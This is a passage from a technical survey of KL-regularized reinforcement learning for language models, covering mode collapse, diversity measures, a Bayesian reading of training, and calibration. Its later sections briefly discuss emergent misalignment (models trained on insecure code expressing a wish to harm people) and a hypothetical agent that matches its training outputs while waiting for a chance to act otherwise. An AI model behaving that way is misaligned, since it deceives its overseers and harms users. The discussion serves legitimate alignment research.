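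| Model | Training reward | Reward from a different model | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the version with a forward penalty stands out clearly. Neither version improved semantic diversity over GRPO. In a third experiment, on drug discovery, MARA found 4% to 12% more distinct high-scoring molecules than REINVENT, an established method, with the same number of reward evaluations. These experiments show that changing the target can help, but none measures how close a policy came to its target.

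### Equal rewards as a test

The rule for equal rewards lets us detect a departure from π* without knowing β or log Z. If two responses earn the same reward but the ratio of their probabilities differs from the ratio under the reference policy, the trained policy is not a tilted distribution. The rule also holds for groups of responses. If every response in two groups is correct, π* keeps the ratio of the groups' total probabilities the same as under the reference policy, so we can compare whole solution methods instead of exact wordings.

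With a reward of 0 or 1, the rule has consequences for several common measures of diversity. Here is how each one compares between π* and the reference policy on the same prompt:

| Measure | At the optimum, relative to the reference |
|---|---|
| Chance that two correct answers use different methods | The same for every β |
| Pass@k | At least as high for every k |
| Number of distinct correct methods in k samples | At least as high for every k |
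| Entropy over all responses | Can be higher or lower |

The tilt never lowers the probability of a correct answer, so pass@k cannot fall. Each correct method also becomes at least as likely as before, so the number of distinct correct methods cannot fall either.

The test has to compare solutions that earn the same reward. Suppose the reference model starts methods A and B equally often, but completes A correctly 90% of the time and B 30% of the time. Its correct solutions then use A three times as often as B. The optimum preserves this ratio, but at a small β it almost always completes either method correctly, so it has to start A about three times as often as B. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) draws this distinction between failing to start a valid family of solutions and failing to finish one. If a method used to fail more often, a model that starts it less often after training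 could therefore be optimizing correctly.

### What trained models show

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It introduces ModeBench, a benchmark of problems with several correct solutions, covering graph coloring, arithmetic puzzles, Python code, algebra and meal planning. An automatic check determines both whether an answer is correct and which solution it represents, so a change of wording does not count as diversity. The main measure is the chance that two correct answers represent different solutions, which π* would leave unchanged.

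They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms (GRPO, its variant Dr. GRPO, and MaxRL) in each of the five domains. Diversity among correct answers fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. In Python, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 after training with Dr. GRPO.

The update that d'Aliberti and colleagues write out has no KL term, so the trained policies had no defined target to miss. But they moved away from the limit of π* as β goes to zero.

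In a further experiment, the researchers did include a KL penalty, training Qwen2.5-0.5B with several values of β and averaging the results over three domains. A larger β preserved more diversity among correct answers but reduced pass@8. If every run had reached the optimum, this diversity would have been the same at every β. Its dependence on β therefore suggests that at least the weakly penalized runs stopped short of the optimum or had a different fixed point.

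This evidence is inconclusive for two reasons. The average includes only problems with enough correct answers, and that set changes as a model improves. The tests also use new problems, on which the models received no reward, so the results combine training error with imperfect generalization.

*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports a similar loss on ordinary mathematics problems. After GRPO, a measure of equation diversity among a Qwen2.5 model's correct answers fell on all six benchmarks, including from 0.59 to 0.38 on school mathematics and from 0.42 to 0.32 on MATH-500. If those runs used a KL penalty, the loss means that training moved the model away from the tilted distribution, but without a penalty there was no unique target.

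Pass@k results also suggest that training falls short of the optimum, π*. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) cites several studies in which training raised the success rate for single answers but lowered pass@k. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that original models can solve more problems than their trained versions when k is large. Average pass@k can fall only if the chance of a correct answer falls on some problems, and π* never lowers that chance on any problem.

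Falling entropy is much weaker evidence that the loss comes from training. According to Lochab and colleagues, Cui and colleagues (2025) attributed the fall to a positive covariance between an output's probability and its advantage. But entropy also falls for this reason along the exact path of tilted distributions. As 1/β increases, the entropy of π* changes at a rate of −Cov(r, log π*). In the running example, the covariance is negative at first, so entropy rises, but it later becomes positive and entropy falls. To judge an observed fall in entropy, we would have to compare it with the fall at the exact optimum for the same β.

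### Unsampled candidates in a recommender

In *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to predict an online shopper's next purchase by generating a short code for one item in a catalogue. After supervised training, they applied GRPO with a KL term (β = 0.001) and a fixed reference. The catalogue is small enough that they could compute the model's probability for every item, so their measurements do not depend on sampling.

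They first prove that reaching the optimum π* would not lower the chance that the purchased item is among the model's top K, for any K. The proof assumes a reward of 1 for the item the user bought and 0 for any other. An item's average reward is then the true probability p that the user buys it, and π* is proportional to π_ref · exp(p/β). This tilt can move one item above another only if the user is more likely to buy the first.

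On a dataset of office products, the share of users whose purchased item ranked in the top 500 fell from 52.8% before GRPO to 47.7% after it, although the ranking of the first ten items improved. Concentrating the distribution cannot explain this loss, because raising all probabilities to the same power leaves their order unchanged. Training must have reversed the order of some pairs of items that the model had previously ranked correctly.

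The cause was the negative advantages of sampled items. Training with only the positive advantages removed the loss in the top 500, but also the improvement at the top. Training with only the negative ones reduced the share of purchased items in the top 500 by 19 to 21 percentage points. In a tabular policy, an update would not change the relative order of unsampled items. In a network that serves all users, lowering an item's score for one user also lowers it for similar users, some of whom will buy the item. If the item is not in those users' samples, no reward raises its score again.

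The KL penalty did not prevent this because GRPO estimates it only on sampled items. Chen and colleagues added a term that preserves the reference model's relative scores among some unsampled items. On office products, the term recovered 4.4 of the 5.1 points lost while keeping the gains at the top.

This study tests ranking order, not the odds between equally rewarded answers. Its training reward also differs from the one in the proof because it penalizes wrong items more if the model ranked them higher, so part of the loss of diversity could come from the reward. But a similar loss of diversity appeared when the researchers used DPO with the model's own top candidates as rejected items, so the reward is not the only cause.

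### How the odds between correct answers drift

Lochab and colleagues derive the drift for GRPO without a KL term. For two correct answers with the same advantage A and probabilities π(1) and π(2), the expected change in their log-odds per step is

η · A · K · (π(1) − π(2)),

where η is the effective learning rate and K is the number of samples. The more likely answer therefore gains on the other, as in the coverage collapse. Even if all correct answers start with equal probability, chance differences between batches break the tie. In a small simulation, the policy then collapsed onto an arbitrary winner.

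*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) reaches a different conclusion for GRPO. It finds that the expected update preserves the odds between correct solutions and that only random sampling makes them drift. The two analyses assume different updates. Lochab and colleagues apply ordinary gradient steps to the logits, while *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* uses an update in which equal advantages give equal growth rates, as in the natural policy gradient. Neither analysis describes language models exactly, because language models share weights between responses.

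A weak KL penalty does little to stop the drift. In the earlier example with two correct responses, unpenalized gradient ascent raised their odds from 2:1 to 14:1 by the time the success rate reached 99%. At that point, the reward gradient still increases the log-odds by 0.0086 per unit step, while a penalty with β = 0.001 would reduce them by only 0.0003. With β = 0.1, the penalty would outweigh the reward gradient, and the odds would be moving back toward 2:1.

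For exact gradient ascent on a tabular policy, the penalty eventually outweighs the reward gradient, which fades as the success rate approaches its maximum. Reaching 99% success takes about 60 steps of size 1, but at β = 0.001 the penalty alone would need roughly 3,700 steps to halve the excess log-odds. A run that stops when its reward levels off would therefore end with far less diversity than the optimum of its objective.

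*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that most updates in standard training come too late to extend what the model can solve and only sharpen its distribution. If so, longer training would reduce diversity. With a KL penalty, however, very long training should eventually reverse this and restore the reference odds, provided π* is the fixed point. Tracking those odds well after the reward has leveled off would show whether a run has yet to reach π* or is converging to a different policy.

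An incomplete search for correct answers can also distort the odds between them. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) analyze the exact regularized optimum when the reward is 1 only for correct answers that appeared in a sample from the original model. Common answers are more likely to appear. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.01. In 16 draws, the first is missing 3% of the time and the second 85%. If only the first appears, the tilt at β = 0.1 multiplies its odds against the second by e^10, from 20:1 to about 440,000:1.

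Gai and colleagues describe a second bias: even when the reward recognizes every correct answer, correct answers that were already more likely gain more probability in absolute terms. This is the equal-reward rule in another form, since the probability of every correct answer grows by the same factor. The bias therefore preserves existing inequality among correct answers without adding to it. Their own measure of diversity does not change at this optimum, because it depends only on the relative probabilities of correct answers.

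Their remedy subtracts a multiple of log π_ref from the reward of correct answers. In the theoretical version, setting this multiple to β makes all correct answers equally likely, as MARA does. Lochab and colleagues add a term to GRPO that penalizes uneven probabilities among correct answers, which raised pass@64 by up to 10 percentage points on AIME 2024. D'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of every solution the model finds and keep training on all of them equally. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, this raised average pass@8 by 34 percentage points compared with Dr. GRPO and increased diversity. All three remedies favor rare correct answers more than π* does, so their success is evidence that diversity is useful but doesn't show that the original target was diverse.

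### Splitting the loss into two parts

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure concentration by the collision probability C, the chance that two responses to the same prompt match. For a desired distribution p and a trained policy π, they write

E[C(π)] − C(p) = (E[C(π)] − C(π*)) + (C(π*) − C(p)),

where the expectation is over training runs. The first part comes from limited data, limited model capacity and imperfect optimization. The second comes from the objective, and better training cannot remove it. The equation is an accounting identity: it holds whatever the numbers are, and Skobelev and colleagues do not measure the two parts for any model.

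In the running example, the split depends strongly on β. If the reference policy is the desired distribution and the trained policy always gives the third response, the collision probability rises by 0.46, from 0.54 to 1, whatever β is. At β = 1, the objective lowers it by 0.20 and training raises it by 0.66. At β = 0.1, the objective accounts for nearly all of the increase.

For verifiable rewards, one version of the split needs no estimate of log Z. If we compare only correct answers and use the reference policy as the baseline, the objective causes none of the loss at any positive β, so all of it comes from training. ModeBench's diversity measure is one minus this collision probability, so applying it to a run with a known KL penalty and a fixed reference, preferably on the run's own training problems, would measure this loss directly.

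Such a measurement would also give a minimum distance from the optimum. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the collision probabilities of two distributions differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence between them. So if a policy answers a prompt correctly with probability P and the diversity of its correct answers has changed by d, its reverse KL divergence from π* is at least P · d². For example, if two correct answers used to differ half the time and now never differ, a policy that always succeeds is at least 0.25 nats from the optimum.

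### Collapse that starts before reinforcement learning

Some concentration comes from the reference model. Xiao and colleagues judge a policy by whether its odds of giving one answer over another match labelers' preferences. Under a KL penalty at β = 1, the optimal odds are the preference odds multiplied by the reference odds. If labelers prefer the first answer 60% of the time but the reference model gives the second 99 times as often, the optimum gives the first only 1.5% of the time. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, a policy practically ignores one side's preference.

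The loss of diversity is a property of the target, so an accurate reward model and perfect training would not remove it. For Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model often gave one of two sampled responses nearly all of their combined probability. Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length cause this imbalance, because each additional token lowers a response's probability.

They replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus for responses whose probability under the reference model exceeds a cutoff. For those responses, the new optimum reproduces the reward model's preferences exactly. At β = 1, the average divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 nats for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The remaining divergence must come from imperfect training or from responses below the cutoff. Whether a model should reproduce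 a 60:40 split in opinion is a separate question, since someone who wants the best answer each time would prefer a more concentrated policy.

Human labels can also make the target more concentrated. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, who found that annotators tend to prefer text that the original model considers likely, even among equally correct answers. If this adds a · log π_ref(y) to the learned reward, the optimum is proportional to

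π_ref(y)^(1 + a/β) · exp(r(y)/β),

where r is the reward without the bias. When a equals β, odds of 2:1 between equally good answers become 4:1. For models trained on preferences, the equal-reward test therefore has to use the learned reward and not a separate judgment of quality.

In 2022, a widely read online post speculated that reinforcement learning had caused text-davinci-002, an OpenAI GPT-3 model, to give the same answers repeatedly, such as 97 when asked for a random number. It later emerged that OpenAI had trained this model by supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply from the AI safety company Conjecture, compared it with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning. The newer model did not keep answering 97, and collapse seemed more common in the supervised one. Conjecture suggested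 that a KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks, may keep a policy's entropy closer to the original model's.

The comparison used only a few prompts and measured the entropy of single tokens. One commenter found text-davinci-003's poetry much less varied than text-davinci-002's, and pointed out that a model's wording can vary even if all its stories end the same way. Later work also found no single cause. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Karouzos and colleagues in which some model families lost most of their diversity during supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO.

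Supervised training can also restore diversity when its data are varied. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Before training, answers from three of the models matched each other at a median of 1.6 to 2.9 times the rate for real respondents. With enough training data, the ratio was close to 1 for all four. If the reference model has already lost diversity, that loss carries over to π*, so comparing the final model with the original pretrained one would wrongly count it as an error of reinforcement learning.

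## Reading KL-regularized training as Bayesian inference

The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by a likelihood and rescales the result. In a 2022 paper, Korbak and colleagues interpreted the reference policy as the prior over responses, exp(r/β) as the likelihood of some evidence about each response, and the tilted distribution as the posterior. Under this interpretation, training is variational inference, which searches a family of manageable distributions for the one closest to a posterior. Here the family consists of the policies that the model's weights can express.

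Variational inference maximizes a lower bound on the log-probability of the evidence. For KL-regularized training, the bound is the objective divided by β:

J(π)/β = E[r(y)]/β − KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ log Z.

The gap between the two sides is KL(π ‖ π*), the shortfall divided by β.

Korbak and colleagues claim two main benefits for this reading. It gives a reason for the KL penalty, which otherwise looks like a patch against distribution collapse, by showing that the penalty turns reward maximization into approximating a posterior. It also separates choosing a target from approximating it, so PPO and rejection sampling become two ways to approximate the same posterior. They also argue that the method works because it approximates this posterior, not because it maximizes reward, since maximizing reward alone degenerates while distribution matching succeeds without being reinforcement learning. The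 claim that maximizing reward alone degenerates has weakened since 2022, because recipes such as DAPO drop the penalty and still produce capable models, though often less varied ones.

The reading depends on four premises:

1. exp(r/β) is, up to a constant factor, the probability of some observation given the response.
2. β reflects how strong that observation is as evidence.
3. The model's own choices determine the whole outcome.
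4. Training ends close to the posterior.

### What is the observation?

Korbak and colleagues define an "optimality variable" O with p(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y)), setting β = 1 and requiring r(y) ≤ 0. If r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, then O = 1 means the text is inoffensive, and π* is the reference policy conditioned on O = 1.

For any other reward with a maximum, we can construct an event to condition on. Subtracting r_max from every reward leaves π* unchanged and makes the exponential weight, exp((r − r_max)/β), a valid probability. This is the acceptance probability of the exact rejection sampler, so π* is the reference policy conditioned on acceptance. But we define that probability from the reward, without observing anything about the response, so calling π* a posterior adds little to the formula.

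A reward of 0 or 1 is closer to real evidence. For any β above zero, π* is the reference policy conditioned on a pass from an imperfect checker, which passes every correct answer and passes an incorrect one with probability e^(−1/β). As β goes to zero, the checker becomes perfect, and π* becomes the reference policy conditioned on the answer being correct.

This works only if the reward is a fixed property of the response. Suppose raters approve one answer 90% of the time and another 50% of the time, and each approval earns a reward of 1. Conditioning on approval would multiply the odds of the first answer over the second by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The KL-regularized objective uses the average reward, so at β = 0.1 it multiplies those odds by e^((0.9 − 0.5)/0.1) = e^4, or about 55. For the optimum to be the posterior given approval, the reward has to be the logarithm of the approval probability, with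 β = 1. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues recommend such rewards for this reason in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023).

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) analyze a related problem with reward models trained on comparisons. They call a response good if a labeler would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a response is good is σ(r − r_ref), where r and r_ref are the reward model's scores for the response and the reference. The reward that makes π* a posterior at β = 1 is therefore log σ(r − r_ref), not the raw score r.

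The raw and transformed scores differ most among responses that are already good. If one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%, the raw scores favor the second by a factor of 10, but the transformed scores by a factor of only 1.01. A reward model probably cannot reliably distinguish two such responses.

The raw score does correspond to an observation of this kind, but an odd one. When r_ref is far above r, σ(r − r_ref) is almost proportional to exp(r). Training on raw scores at β = 1 therefore amounts to conditioning on a win against an opponent that hardly any response could beat. The running example shows how the posterior changes with the opponent:

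| Observation | Posterior over the three responses |
|---|---|
| Preferred to a response with reward 1 | (0.521, 0.277, 0.202) |
| Preferred to a response with reward 5 | (0.360, 0.276, 0.364) |
| Raw reward at β = 1 | (0.353, 0.274, 0.373) |

Wang and colleagues tested the transformed reward by training a small PaLM 2 model with PPO to be helpful and harmless. For helpfulness, they set r_ref at the 85th percentile of the starting model's rewards. The transformed reward gave larger improvements than the raw one at every level of KL. It also made goals easier to combine, because the likelihoods of independent observations multiply and their logarithms add. The combined reward raises the probability of a response that beats the reference 90% of the time on both goals 1.8 times as much as that of a response with win rates of 45% and 99%, although the two have the same total raw score. The Bayesian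 reading helps in choosing the reward here, whether or not PPO reached the posterior.

Best-of-n sampling has a more literal Bayesian interpretation than most KL-regularized training. If no two draws have the same reward, its output distribution is exactly the reference policy conditioned on the response having a higher reward than n − 1 other draws.

### β as the strength of evidence

If the reward is the log-probability of a real observation, Bayes' rule requires β = 1. Any other β raises the likelihood to the power 1/β. With β = 0.1, the policy behaves as though ten independent raters had approved the response, and the factor of 1.8 from the approval example becomes 1.8^10 ≈ 357. Ten independent approvals could justify such an update, but a single reward model could not, because running it ten times produces the same score and no new evidence.

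For an automatic check, β also has a natural value. If a checker passes every correct answer and 1% of incorrect ones, a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 100, which corresponds to β = 1/log 100 ≈ 0.22. Developers commonly choose a much smaller β. At β = 0.04, the implied rate of false passes is about 1 in 70 billion, and at 0.001 it is about 10^(−434). No real checker is that reliable, so these values cannot reflect how much anyone trusts the reward.

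Developers choose β for its effect on the trained model, and Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers limited guidance for choosing it. One could argue that β sets a useful compromise even when it has no meaning as evidence. That argument is reasonable as engineering, but anyone who makes it gives up the claim that the posterior is what a rational observer should believe.

They also note that their account did not explain why expected reward grows roughly in proportion to √KL during training. Exact tilts of normally distributed rewards have this property, as calculated earlier. The growth pattern is therefore compatible with the Bayesian reading if training moves through something close to a series of tilts.

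### Acting in an environment

When a model writes a whole response, it determines every token. The optimal policy can differ from the posterior when some tokens come from elsewhere, such as web search results or a user's replies.

Suppose one action always earns 0.5, while another, a gamble, earns 1 or 0 with equal probability. The reference policy picks each half the time, and β = 0.1. The two actions have the same expected reward, so the KL-regularized optimum also picks each half the time. But conditioning on success, with likelihood exp((r − 1)/β), gives the gamble a probability of 98.7%. The posterior over whole episodes changes the probabilities of chance outcomes as well as those of actions, since a successful episode was probably a lucky one, and an agent that followed this posterior would take bad risks.

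J/β is still a lower bound on log Z in this case, but no policy can make the two equal. The highest possible value of J/β is 5, while log Z is about 8.6. So training can still be described as variational inference, though its exact optimum is no longer the posterior.

In an online exchange about the 2022 paper, readers raised the interactive case and also objected more broadly that the best action is not random, so an ideal policy would often have no entropy. They argued that a developer who wants varied outputs should reward variety directly. The authors replied that the importance of staying close to the original distribution depends on what the model is for. They said it may be valuable in itself for a system that answers questions from human knowledge, but may be only a means to an end for a decision-maker acting in the world.

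Korbak later gave a stronger defense of the prior. Nobody can be certain of having the right reward function, and a capable model may find unexpected ways to maximize a wrong one. Human text contains a lot of information about what people want, and staying close to it may keep a model's behavior understandable. This argument supports some constraint towards the reference policy, but not the reverse KL divergence in particular. It is also weak when β is so small that the higher probability the prior gives to good responses than to bad ones has almost no effect on π*.

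Korbak also describes alignment as a sequence of updates, in which each posterior becomes the prior for the next. If each stage reaches its exact posterior, training on reward r₁ and then on r₂, with the first stage's policy as the reference for the second, should give π_ref · exp(r₁/β₁ + r₂/β₂)/Z. The reverse order should give the same policy, so if the order changes the final model, at least one stage did not reach its posterior.

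### A theorem and an empirical claim

The objective's optimum provably has the form of a posterior, but whether a trained model approximates that posterior is an empirical question that depends on everything that can stop training from converging. Korbak likewise distinguishes conditioning "in the limit" from the claim that trained policies are best seen as conditional models.

On the small models where researchers could measure it, PPO ended about one nat from π* on two short text-generation tasks, and much farther away on another. "Approximately Bayesian" is not specific enough to describe such a miss. It helps to ask which prior and which likelihood the trained policy would be exact for. Several of the departures described earlier have a simple answer:

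| Source of the departure | Resulting policy, before rescaling | As a Bayesian update |
|---|---|---|
| T exact rounds with reference resets | π_ref · exp(T · r/β) | Counts the evidence T times |
| Standardized 0/1 rewards | π_ref · exp(r/β′), with β′ different for each prompt | Weights the evidence by the prompt's difficulty |
| Forward KL penalty | π_ref/(Λ − r) | Uses a different likelihood |
| Sharpening | π_ref^α · exp(r/β), with α above 1 | Counts the prior α times |

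In the running example at β = 1, counting the evidence twice overshoots the expected reward of π*. Counting the prior twice gives (0.728, 0.162, 0.110), which has a slightly lower expected reward than no training.

We can correct a bias of known form by reweighting samples. For example, after two rounds with resets, weighting each sample by exp(−r/β) recovers π*. But reweighting can't restore a response that the policy no longer gives. Losing coverage therefore undermines the Bayesian reading more than a wrong β does, even when the shortfall is smaller.

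### The conditioning hypothesis

Hubinger and colleagues proposed a broader claim, the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, training on human feedback produces a predictive model that acts like the pretrained model conditioned on some observation, such as "the following was written by a helpful assistant". The alternative is that training produces an agent that pursues reward or some other goal. The difference matters for safety because developers could make a predictive model safer by choosing a better observation to condition on, but that would not stop an agent from pursuing its goal.

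They call the hypothesis plausible but uncertain and describe two ways it could fail. First, a pretrained model has to predict goal-directed people, so it contains machinery for planning, and training could lead the model to use this machinery to choose its own outputs. Second, an agent with a simple goal, which works out for itself what earns reward, could be easier to encode in the weights than a complicated observation. To prevent the first failure, they suggest mixing in pretraining data or using a KL penalty, so that the model has to remain capable of general prediction.

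A shortfall of zero would not settle the question, because the tilted distribution specifies outputs only on the training prompts. An agent that gave exactly those outputs while waiting for a chance to do something else would also have a shortfall of zero. Conversely, a policy far from π* could still be the pretrained model conditioned on some other observation, since any policy that stays within the reference policy's support is the tilt for some reward. The hypothesis is informative only if the observation is simple enough that we can use it to predict what the model does on new prompts.

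*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the idea a more testable form, in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is then evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

This reading accounts for emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code also makes it express a desire to harm people. Suppose the model initially assigns a 1% probability to the Assistant being malicious. Suppose also that it assigns a 90% probability to a malicious character writing a vulnerable program, and 1% to any other character doing so. One vulnerable program then raises the probability that the Assistant is malicious from 1% to 48%. If the user explicitly asked for insecure code, both kinds of character would write it, so the probability stays near 1%.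 This matches experiments in which researchers added such requests to the training prompts and the broad misalignment did not appear.

The tilted distribution, by contrast, updates each prompt separately. If training also included unrelated questions on which every answer earned the same reward, π* would leave the model's answers to those questions unchanged, however much insecure code training rewarded on other prompts. Emergent misalignment is therefore evidence for Bayesian updating about a character, but not for the posterior of Korbak and colleagues. Moreover, most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't involve a reward or β.

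Studies of the models' internals support the same conclusion. Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found internal features associated with misaligned characters. One of these features largely controlled the misalignment, and a few hundred harmless examples were enough to reverse it. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that pretrained models encode emotion as accurately as their instruction-tuned versions, which suggests that later training selects from what the model learned in pretraining. We would also expect this if an agent had reused the same representations, so it doesn't distinguish well between the two hypotheses.

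*Story Imprinting* (2026) complicates the account of training as evidence. When models were trained only on third-person stories about human characters, the Assistant took on some of those characters' traits, although the stories provided no direct evidence about the Assistant. Shared representations explain this more easily than a rational update does. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their model is and leave open whether something other than the Assistant also drives behavior.

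Mode collapse is evidence against the exact form of the hypothesis. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that trained models lose diversity in a way the theoretical limit does not predict. (A small β with graded rewards does predict some loss of diversity, but not among equally rewarded answers.) They reply that a limiting result is only suggestive of what happens in practice, and that a narrower model may even be safer because it assigns less probability to text that no human would write.

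### Calibration before and after training

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% probability are right 70% of the time. Korbak and colleagues listed well-calibrated uncertainty as a benefit of preserving a model's distribution, so losing calibration might seem to refute the Bayesian reading.

The loss of calibration after instruction tuning is well documented. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Pretrained models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but instruction-tuned models were not. Pretrained models also lost calibration when they reasoned step by step, so comparing a pretrained model's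 short answers with an instruction-tuned model's long ones mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of step-by-step reasoning.

They explain the good calibration by the pretraining loss. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60%, lowering the probability of its top answers would reduce the loss, and training should make such an easy improvement. This requires that the model can estimate its confidence before it starts to write, which is harder when a long chain of reasoning comes before the answer.

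Reward training has no such pressure, and even its exact optimum can be overconfident. Suppose a model cannot tell apart a set of questions on which answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and starts out perfectly calibrated. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the best policy available to it is proportional to π_ref · exp(p/β), where p is the answer's chance of being right:

| Policy | Probability of A | How often A is right |
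|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Reference conditioned on being correct | 0.84 | 0.70 |

The last row is a posterior, but it is also overconfident, because it describes which answers appear among the correct ones, and the more likely answer is overrepresented there. Poor calibration after training is therefore not evidence that a model failed to reach π*, or that it isn't a conditional of the pretrained model. But it does remove one of the practical benefits that the Bayesian reading seemed to offer.

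Other findings suggest that the target does not fully explain poor calibration. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions. Averaging over paraphrases hardly improved the pretrained model's calibration, so it was already well calibrated on each wording, and the paper suggests that later training may have caused overfitting. Exact tilting would treat two paraphrases alike if the reference policy and the reward both did. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it comes from a user. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites preference collapse as an explanation for poor calibration.

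The choice of reward also affects calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used the model's own token-level confidence as the reward and improved calibration without reducing accuracy, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to damage calibration. Korbak notes that the usual objective doesn't reward uncertainty estimates that track a model's error rate, and suggests that feedback may have to cover a distribution of responses instead of one response at a time.

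*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes such a reward, which subtracts the absolute difference between the model's confidence and the answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If an answer is right 70% of the time, the expected penalty at confidence c is 0.7 − 0.4c. This is smallest at c = 1, so the term would encourage overconfidence. If the difference were squared, the expected penalty would be smallest at c = 0.7.
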